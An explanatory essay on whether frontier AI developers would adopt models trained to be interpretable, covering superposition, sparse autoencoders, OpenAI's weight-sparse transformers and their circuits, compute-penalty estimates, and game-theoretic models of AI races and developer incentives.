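# Would frontier AI developers train models that are built to be interpretable?

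## The two approaches and the question between them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network turns an input into an output. Developers build a large language model (a network that produces text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) with a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs are good. Interpretability research is needed because no programmer wrote the rules the trained model uses to answer a question.

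Developers can take two broad approaches to making such a program readable. They can change the training so that the finished model has parts a person can understand, or they can train for capability alone and then try to reverse-engineer the finished model with separate tools. The second approach is the norm, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) complain in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They write for Guide Labs, a company that takes the first approach. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

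### Neurons and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

Models are harder to interpret because a single neuron often stands for more than one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

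A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons help represent several concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. Each network received a list of numbers, each showing how strongly one concept was present, and had to compress the list into fewer numbers and then recover the original. With two neurons and three equally important and equally rare concepts, the best solution is to represent the concepts as three arrows in the plane, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle.

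Suppose the concepts are Korean text, HTTP requests and citations. To recover a concept, the network measures how far the two activations point along that concept's arrow, and a ReLU then removes anything negative. (The two neurons in this toy layer can themselves take negative values.) The arithmetic works out as follows:

| Present in the text | Activations of the two neurons | Recovered: Korean, HTTP, citation |
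|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| HTTP request | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Citation | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Korean text and HTTP request | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

Two neurons can carry three concepts without error as long as the concepts occur one at a time. When two occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three occur together, they cancel out. Whether this works better than reserving one neuron for each of two concepts depends on how rare the concepts are. If each occurs independently in 1 passage in 100, about 3 passages in 100 contain exactly one of them and only about 3 in 10,000 contain more than one. A network with reserved neurons would miss the third concept every time. Elhage and colleagues found this dependence on rarity in their networks. When concepts were nearly always present, the networks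 kept the most important ones and dropped the rest, and superposition appeared as the concepts became rarer. Language is full of rare concepts. For example, a model may hold facts about a person whose name makes up less than a millionth of its training text.

The table also shows why the neurons are hard to read. An activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean an HTTP request or a citation, and only someone who knows all three arrows and looks at both neurons can tell which. A real model has many thousands of neurons, and nobody knows in advance how many arrows there are or where they point.

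It is less certain how much of the mixing of meanings in large models comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks. Cammarata offers a rival account, in which much of the apparent mixing may come from neurons that generalise across related patterns. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) takes this account as its starting point.

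### Readable from the start, or examined afterwards

An interpretable-by-design model has an architecture or training objective that forces its internal parts to be readable by people. One way to build such a model is to remove most of its connections. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost all weights are nonzero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, set all but the largest weights to zero at every training step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations. In one of these models, trained on Python code, one neuron responded to any opening quotation mark and another distinguished single marks from double ones.

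A post-hoc method examines a model after training, without having shaped how it was trained. The sparse autoencoder, which Bricken and colleagues used, is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few arrows out of a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations for one piece of text, each d is the arrow of one candidate concept (a "feature"), each f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce x accurately while using few features at once. In the toy example, a successful autoencoder would receive only the pairs of activations in the middle column and recover the three arrows behind them. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded samples. The list they studied most closely had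 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. People find out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the by-design literature, distinguishes the two approaches by a causal test. A model is interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. The quotation-mark neuron passes because the sparse model cannot close a string correctly without it. A sparse autoencoder fails because it sits beside the model it describes, and the model runs the same without it. Its account is also only approximate (hence the ≈ above), which raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. Some post-hoc methods reduce this problem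 by altering the model's own components and observing how the output changes. According to the survey, however, their findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into a picture of the whole model.

Models designed to be interpretable are not guaranteed to be interpretable. According to the survey, the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable a design is, and researchers mostly rely on proxies such as sparsity, which can be high even when a model's parts have no stable meaning to a person.

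### Three strategies, and five families of designs

*Toy Models of Superposition* set out three strategies for dealing with superposition. Researchers could train models without it, leave it in place and decompose the activations afterwards, or train models with somewhat less of it and then decompose what was left. Elhage and colleagues thought all three were possible if the resulting model did not have to be competitive, but very difficult for large language models.

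Their reasoning about how much performance a model would lose without superposition is more mixed than that verdict suggests. In the toy networks, an extra penalty on activations was enough to remove superposition, but the networks then fit the data less well. For a fixed number of neurons, they expected the loss in real models to be large. But computation is scarcer than neurons, and a model that computed only the neurons active at a given moment might gain little from superposition. They also noted that a small initial reduction in superposition should barely affect performance, because training settles at the amount where a little more or less makes almost no difference. This is an argument for the combined strategy.

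Several of the same researchers later abandoned the first strategy for decomposition because they found that neurons could stay polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on for only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and gives equal probability to the other three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it switches on for two situations, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations. They concluded that architectural changes could not produce a language model with only single-meaning neurons, but this doesn't rule out designs that are much more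 readable than usual.

Work on such designs has continued, largely outside Anthropic's programme. Gao, Meng and colleagues sort it into five families:

| Family | What makes the model readable | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each step has a simple mathematical form | Additive models, which sum one curve per input variable | Less expressive, slower to train |
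| Concept alignment | Internal variables stand for human concepts | Concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled concepts and compute the answer from them | May need labels; can discard useful information |
| Representational decomposability | Different meanings occupy separate directions | Backpack language models, which give each word several fixed "sense" vectors and add them up | Simple sums may miss meanings that interact |
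| Explicit modularisation | A router sends each input to specialised sub-networks ("experts") | MONET, which has a very large number of tiny experts | Routing is hard to keep balanced |
| Latent sparsity induction | Training leaves few active connections or neurons | Weight-sparse models | Harder to train, possibly less capable |

Developers already use experts and routers for efficiency, but a standard model of this type divides the work to balance the load, and its experts need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Many concept-based designs include a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries whatever the labelled concepts leave out. This protects performance but also gives the model a route to its output that nobody can read. The survey, which covers work up to late 2025, found that researchers had tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

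### What an auditor needs

An auditor here is someone who did not train a model but has to judge whether it is safe to use. Testing behaviour helps, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that audits, and with them certification, insurance and procurement, need causal evidence about what happens inside the model. To get that evidence, an auditor needs a method whose explanations are faithful, as well as white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activations in addition to its outputs.

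The auditor also needs to understand the whole model, because an explanation of one answer is little evidence about the next million. Elhage and colleagues saw a complete list of a model's features as the main goal, since only with a complete list can anyone claim that some kind of mechanism is absent. Any model that represents the world well will have features for deception, so even with a complete list, the useful finding would be that those features play no part in certain computations. Moving from single cases to the whole model remains hard, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes superposition among the weights as a central obstacle.

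All of this evidence has to be about the model that people use. Building a model to be readable makes only that model's weights readable. If a developer builds a readable model for research but deploys a dense one, the auditor must examine the dense one, and the readable model is evidence about it only to the extent that someone can show the two compute in the same way. An auditor with white-box access can try post-hoc methods on any model, whether or not its developer trained it to be interpretable.

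The choice between the two research strategies depends largely on whether leading developers would ever adopt a readable architecture. If they would do so once researchers had made its drawbacks small enough, and that is achievable, work on such architectures could give auditors a kind of evidence that post-hoc tools struggle to supply. If they never would, the work would still have scientific value. Elhage and colleagues thought that even an uncompetitive model without superposition would help researchers, who could use it as a known answer when studying ordinary models. But the work would do little directly to help audit deployed systems.

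There are roughly three views on whether frontier developers would adopt models built to be interpretable. The first is that adoption is infeasible. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues say their own weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. The second is that the interpretability tax (the extra compute, money or time such a model needs, or the capability it loses, compared with an ordinary one) is small and matters less with scale. Madsen and colleagues claim this based on Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The third is that adoption is unnecessary because people can read ordinary models well enough. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, with no extra training. Whether people can read models well enough depends on the standard,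 and the essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* expresses doubt that either interpretability or behavioural testing will offer high reliability for systems far more capable than people.

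## Theoretical arguments about developers' incentives

The case against adoption is mostly an economic argument. It runs as follows:

1. Training a model to be interpretable costs capability.
2. Capability decides a developer's position in the market.
3. Most of the safety benefit goes to people other than the developer.
4. So each developer declines, even if all of them would prefer that everyone adopted.

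Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the general version of this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They wrote about "responsible development", which covers testing, assessing a system's social effects before release, and delaying or abandoning projects that are not safe enough. Interpretable training fits their description because the developer spends money and time on it before anyone benefits.

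### The cost in capability, and a debate from 2019

Results so far differ widely on how much capability a model loses when it is trained to be interpretable. OpenAI's weight-sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times the training compute of dense models with the same ability, whereas Guide Labs claims a small penalty for Steerling-8B.

Making models interpretable could even benefit developers, since an engineer who understands why a model works might be able to build a better one. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, hoped for this. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described Olah's position in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* after long conversations with him, and Olah confirmed that the account was largely accurate. Machine learning researchers mostly make progress by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raises benchmark scores. Olah wanted the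 field to practise "deliberate design" instead, finding out why a model works and using that knowledge to improve it. If deliberate design could beat trial and error, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt it.

Olah himself doubted that this was close. In the discussion below the post, he said "principled model design" would need a lot of progress to compete with the existing approach and neural architecture search, in which a program tries out many network designs automatically. He called these "formidable competitors". For example, his team had found that the neurons detecting three-dimensional curvature in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, were clustered in one place, which suggested adding neurons there to improve how well the network handled shape. Meanwhile, someone else had added new layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

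Rohin Shah questioned whether blind search works as well as it seems to, since nobody sees all the random combinations that fail. Raemon, another commenter, worried that partial understanding might be enough to build very capable systems but not to make them safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably produce it anyway, and that transparency research at least made safer approaches possible.

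Steven Byrnes argued that understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model is great for safety, while understanding why an architecture or training method works mainly helps capability. He expected competition to produce knowledge about architectures by default, but thought understanding trained models would take deliberate effort. Olah answered that looking inside models could also teach researchers about architectures, because they learn little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the model got better or worse. When Olah asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all wanted it to give them steps for improving their models.

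If Olah is right about this, interpretability research could pay for itself. But a developer could learn these lessons from small research models, or by studying its own models after training, and still deploy a dense model. A commercial return on understanding models is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that developers would adopt models built to be interpretable.

### Market position and who benefits

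Being ahead matters to the extent that it brings lasting advantages. According to Askell and colleagues, a leader can protect its innovations with patents or secrecy, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers early. But followers can copy the leader's research, see what the market wants and wait for the rules to become clear, and some management researchers argue that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues therefore describe their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. They also note that the race to develop AI may have no finish line. Companies in such a race can fall behind and recover, but they always have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small.

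The claim that most of the benefit goes to others is strongest for large accidents. A car with faulty brakes can injure pedestrians as well as its owner. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Supply chains can weaken incentives further. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a language model provider that sells to several competing firms, which build products on the model. The competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may spend too little because it does not receive all the value its safety work creates. A frontier developer is in the provider's position whenever another company builds on its model.

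Unlike most safety spending, however, spending on interpretability might help people judge how risky a system is. According to Askell and colleagues, markets reward safe AI poorly partly because neural networks are so hard to explain that buyers, regulators and even developers cannot make this judgment. Buyers who could tell that a model was safer might pay more for it. The developer would also benefit directly by finding faults before release. All this depends on whether outsiders can learn something about a model's safety from its readable parts.

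Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and market forces make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

### The decision as an inequality

A developer that cares only about profit would adopt an interpretable design if

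R + L > C + P

Here R is the added revenue from customers who value readability, L is the liability and failure costs the developer avoids, C is the added cost of compute, and P is the profit the developer loses by falling behind its rivals. Harm to others counts only where the law or the market makes the developer bear the cost.

Suppose, with invented figures, that R is $1 billion over a model's life, L is $0.5 billion, C is $2 billion and P is $5 billion. Adoption then falls $5.5 billion short. Doubling both benefits would still leave it $4 billion short, whereas removing the loss of position would leave it only $0.5 billion short. The three changes that people most often propose act on different terms:

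| Change | Terms | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | L and P | Liability and fines raise L. A rule that binds every developer lowers P, because rivals bear the same penalty. |
| Specialised markets | R and P | Buyers who must justify their decisions may pay more for a readable model and care less about who leads on general capability. |
| Cheaper designs | C and P | The developer needs less extra compute and falls less far behind. |

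A developer could also leave its product unchanged and build a second, more readable model that imitates the product or runs alongside it, for people to study instead. This takes P close to zero, but the product stays opaque.

The inequality is a simplification. It takes rivals' behavior as given, although P depends on it. It also ignores that a developer could sell a readable model in one market and a dense one everywhere else. Companies also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues assumed that they care only about profit as a kind of worst case and did not find it plausible, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 despite the competition. A developer under pressure from a regulator or its own staff may choose whatever satisfies them, even if another measure would provide more safety for the same money.

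### How far a penalty sets a developer back

The size of P depends on how far behind a developer falls, and there is a rough way to convert extra compute into time. Suppose an interpretable model needs k times as much training compute as a dense model of the same ability, and developers' compute grows by a factor of g each year. A developer that switches can match today's dense models once its compute has grown k-fold, which takes

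delay = ln k / ln g years

In September 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training compute was growing about 5x a year. At that rate, a 100-fold compute penalty delays a developer by ln(100) / ln(5), or 2.9 years, and a 1,000-fold penalty by 4.3 years. Because its rivals' compute keeps growing too, the developer stays 2.9 years behind for as long as the penalty stays at 100-fold.

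Leads at the frontier are much shorter than that. The leader on Epoch's index of model capabilities changed after a median of seven weeks. Compute grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of about 1.24 in seven weeks, so a compute penalty of only 24 percent would set a developer back by that long.

How long a model stays on top depends partly on when companies happen to release their models, so the seven-week figure doesn't measure how far behind the runner-up is. The figure can also be read as encouraging, because the lead changes several times a year and the companies that lose it carry on. A company can evidently survive a delay of a few weeks, though it might not survive a delay of three years.

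Better algorithms shorten the delay if they help both kinds of model. Suppose, as an assumption, that they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year:

| Yearly growth | Delay at 100x | Delay at 1,000x | Penalty equal to seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (compute only) | 2.9 years | 4.3 years | 1.24x |
| 15x (compute and algorithms) | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.44x |

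Researchers develop most algorithms for dense models, and some improvements may not carry over to interpretable ones. If dense models became three times as efficient in a year and interpretable models only twice as efficient, a 100-fold efficiency penalty for interpretability would grow to 150-fold.

The conversion also assumes a very simple relationship between compute and a developer's progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. The paper does not consider interpretable training, but a k-fold penalty has the same effect in its model as dividing research compute by k. The paper's formula then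 gives delays of 2.8 years for a 100-fold penalty and 4.4 years for a 1,000-fold penalty, close to the simple estimate.

A penalty at inference, when the model answers users, recurs with every use. In Gan's baseline, a laboratory puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, which leaves 45 percent for customers. If each answer took twice as much compute, serving the same customers would take 90 percent and leave 5 percent for capability research. By the same formula, development that would have taken 18 months would take 33. The laboratory could avoid this by raising prices or serving fewer people, but it would lose revenue. For a popular model, a modest penalty at inference could therefore matter more than a larger one in training.

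### Formal models of the race

The inequality takes rivals' behaviour as given, whereas game theorists try to work it out. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* that much of the later work follows. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others.

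In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added risk, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and five teams choose s = 1/5, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

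The important quantity for interpretable design is μ, which measures how much teams differ in capability relative to the capability they would give up for full safety. A crude illustration treats readability as safety and assumes that full readability sets a developer back 2.9 years, while developers' capabilities span half a year. Then μ is about 0.17, and three teams with full enmity choose a safety level s of about 0.06. If full readability set a developer back half a year, μ would be 1 and they would choose s ≈ 0.33. Reducing this setback raises safety a lot in this model, but the race still keeps the teams well short of full safety.

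When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a smaller lead means less safety. evhub reports that Olah had a similar idea in 2019. If the largest AI coalition had a strong lead, it might be able to use its models for some time only as "microscopes", which people study for what they have learned and which never act in the world.

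*Racing to the Precipice* fixes the rate at which safety costs capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the trade-off vary with how capable the system is. Companies buy compute and divide it between performance, Xₚ, and safety, Xₛ:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α / p^θ

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and A, B, α and β describe how productive each kind of spending is. The exponent θ represents the safety tax, the cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. A high θ means safety gets much harder as performance rises. θ can be zero or negative where only safe products sell, as may be true of self-driving cars.

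If a company multiplies both kinds of spending by a factor m, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of m^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, doubling all spending raises the odds by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and cuts them by 29 percent if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically and found that, among identical companies, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β. The corresponding question for interpretable designs is whether models become harder or easier to make readable as they grow. If it gets harder, cheaper compute alone will not solve the problem.

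They also found that a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that company can win without neglecting safety. But a small subsidy can do harm, since it may only narrow the gap between competitors. Public funding for an interpretable frontier model could have the same problem.

Even a design that every developer adopts might not reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues, in which a breakthrough makes safety easier for every company to achieve. Companies can keep performance the same and accept the lower risk, or they can build more capable systems, which raises the risk again. Competition pushes them towards more capability, which can cancel the safety benefit completely, except when a company is already close to the highest performance it can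 practically reach. Similarly, a developer might release a model sooner or give it more autonomy because it can interpret the model.

Gan estimates how much of the pressure comes from competition for position and how much from harm that developers do not bear. In these estimates, three racing laboratories complete the period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the common rule. Removing competition for position first closes more than 90 percent of that gap. That share depends on which force is removed first, because each makes the other stronger. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap. With a starting probability of 25 percent, it accounts for 44 percent.

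On these figures, making developers liable for harm or requiring them to devote more resources to safety would leave much of the pressure in place. If every laboratory had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety but could race as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Restraint by a single laboratory also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The numbers are illustrative, however. Several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they concern the speed of research, not the choice of architecture.

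### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether a developer should decline regardless of what others do depends on the payoffs. Following Askell and colleagues, let a be a developer's payoff if it and its rival both adopt, b if it adopts alone, c if only the rival adopts, and d if neither does. If the developer thinks its rival will adopt with probability p, it should adopt when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

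Two sets of invented payoffs give very different results:

| Game | a | b | c | d | The developer adopts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | never |
| Assurance game ("stag hunt") | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | p is above 2/3 |

In both games, the two developers prefer joint adoption of interpretable models to joint refusal. The games differ only in c, the payoff from keeping a dense model while the rival switches. In the prisoner's dilemma, c is high enough that a developer would keep its dense model even if it were certain the rival would switch, so someone has to change the payoffs for either to adopt. In the assurance game, c is lower, and each developer will adopt if it is confident enough that the other will.

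The size of the interpretability tax therefore affects which game developers are playing. With a penalty of 100, the developer that keeps its dense model gains a lead of almost three years, and c probably exceeds a. With a penalty of 1.2, it gains only a few weeks, and the shared benefits of adoption could be worth more than that lead. A design with a smaller penalty can change the kind of agreement developers need, even if the penalty is still too large for any developer to adopt the design alone.

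Assurance requires a way to check what rivals are doing. An inspector with access to the weights could easily verify an agreement about sparsity by counting how many are zero. An agreement about interpretability would be harder to verify, since researchers have no accepted measure of it. Askell and colleagues point to the mixed record of self-regulation in other industries. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose sanctions.

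Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, because a company that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Starting level with each other and with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace with it than by racing if the effective hazard of racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least

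(1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if joint racing raised both firms' profits by 10 percent a year and safety research advanced at half the top speed, the threshold would be 5 percent a year.

However, a shared interest in restraint doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh found that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, while restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not when the hazard is high. In between, both are possible, which resembles the assurance game. Their firms are selfish and care about a disaster only because it would end their own profits, so the third premise of the adoption argument does not rule out cooperation. Cooperation depends on whether the developer's own share of the loss is large enough.

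These models disagree about transparency. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero when no team knows any capabilities and 42 percent when all of them are public. The results probably differ because the teams in this model choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to reward or punish each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models races between states, identifies effects in both directions, with states competing less if they learn that they are far apart.

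*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some behavioural evidence. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, which is consistent with conditional cooperation, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game differs greatly from a decision about training a frontier model, but the results suggest that developers who are behind may be the hardest to bring into an agreement on interpretable design, since going back to dense models would be a quick way to catch up.

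## Experiments that train sparse models

The estimate that a readable model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute comes from one line of experiments on models whose weights are mostly zero. Other kinds of sparsity need much less compute, and developers already use some of them because they make models cheaper to run. If these kinds also made models readable, developers would have a commercial reason to adopt a readable design.

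### How OpenAI trained its weight-sparse models

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each position in the list is called a channel. Two kinds of layer alternate in reading from this list and adding to it. The MLP layers contain the neurons described earlier and work on one token at a time. The attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention layer contains several heads. A head compares a "query" computed at the current token with "keys" at earlier tokens, then copies the "values" from the tokens whose keys match.

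Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, most of them with eight layers, on Python code generated by GPT-4 models. At every training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, a matrix that may keep two of its four weights might hold 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. If the next update changes these to 0.8, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1, the procedure keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. A connection that was zero can therefore return, so training searches for which connections to keep as well as what their values should be.

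The models started out dense, and the number of nonzero weights fell over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models. The procedure was designed to leave every neuron at least four connections, since a neuron with fewer might stop responding to anything. It also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and readability, but too much made it worse.

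### Twenty tasks and the circuits behind them

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. In a third, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string.

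They then looked for the circuit behind each task, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do it alone. A second training process learned a mask that switched individual nodes on or off, where a node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single point at which a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The process minimised

task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets the price of each extra node, and the final mask kept just enough nodes to reach a fixed level of performance. For every node outside the circuit, the researchers substituted its average activation. This step, called mean ablation, removes whatever the node conveys about the particular input but leaves its usual level in place. They also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit from the full model, and performance on the task collapsed.

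OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted Python equally well. Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes it more readable but less capable, while making the model larger allows better combinations of readability and capability. More training data improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits bigger, which is a bad sign for using this method on frontier models, since developers train those on vastly more text.

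The clearest circuit closes a string, using 12 nodes and 9 connections (edges) between them. Given an unfinished line such as print("hello, it works as follows:

1. In an early MLP layer, the first of the two quotation-mark neurons described earlier detects the opening mark, and the second its type (positive for double, negative for single).
2. A later attention head takes its key from the first neuron, so it attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
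3. The same head takes its value from the second neuron, so it copies the type of mark to the current token.
4. The copied number raises the probability of the matching closing mark.

The head's query hardly matters because it is almost the same everywhere. When Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant across the whole training distribution, the model's loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output.

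The bracket circuit shows why an auditor might want this kind of explanation, which can help predict failures. One channel represents nesting depth, and the model computes it by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability, which had not been trained to be interpretable.

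This circuit is also much harder to understand. Its description covers six channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The description omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. In the harder tasks, concepts often remained spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and they think some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

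### Why weight-sparse models cost so much

The 100- to 1,000-fold penalty applies both to training the model and to every use of it. Part of the penalty arises because GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, multiply matrices in rectangular blocks on dedicated circuits called Tensor Cores. On Nvidia's H100, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A chip could save time by skipping blocks that contain only zeros, but weight-sparse training scatters the nonzero weights irregularly. Even if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a typical block of 128 by 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights, so the chip has to process it.

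A chip designed for sparse models would face a similar problem, because it would need wiring to carry each weight to its own arithmetic circuit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic circuits. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models of this kind can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

They think engineering could reduce the rest of the cost:

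| Source of cost | Possible remedy | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by zeros | Use the chip's general-purpose circuits | Faster than Tensor Cores when under 1 percent of weights are nonzero |
| Irregular positions of the weights | Require two zeros in every four weights | At most a twofold gain |
| Picking out the largest values | Search for a cut-off instead of sorting | Large gains, mainly for activations |
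| Computing updates for weights that stay at zero | Approximate the selection or spread it over many steps | Still an idea |
| Storing running averages for every weight | Keep them only for the most important weights | Made training clearly worse in early tests |
| Starting from a dense model | Cut the weights within the first few steps | Similar final results in some tests |
| Neurons that never respond | Reset them during training | Needs better techniques |

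A rough calculation suggests an upper limit on the speedup. A multiplication that used only 1 weight in 1,000, on circuits about 16 times slower, would take about a sixtieth as long as the dense multiplication. If every part of training and use sped up by that much, a 1,000-fold penalty would shrink to about 17-fold, which is still a delay of about 1.8 years if developers' compute grows fivefold a year. A 100-fold penalty would shrink to less than twofold. The real gains would be smaller, because the calculation ignores the time needed to move data around the chip, and because half-solved problems such as the updates would take up most of the time once the multiplications were fast.

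Gao and colleagues do not expect to close the gap enough to train frontier models this way. According to their summary of the work, their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. They think such a model could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition. They also want to use sparse models to explain dense ones through trained connections called bridges.

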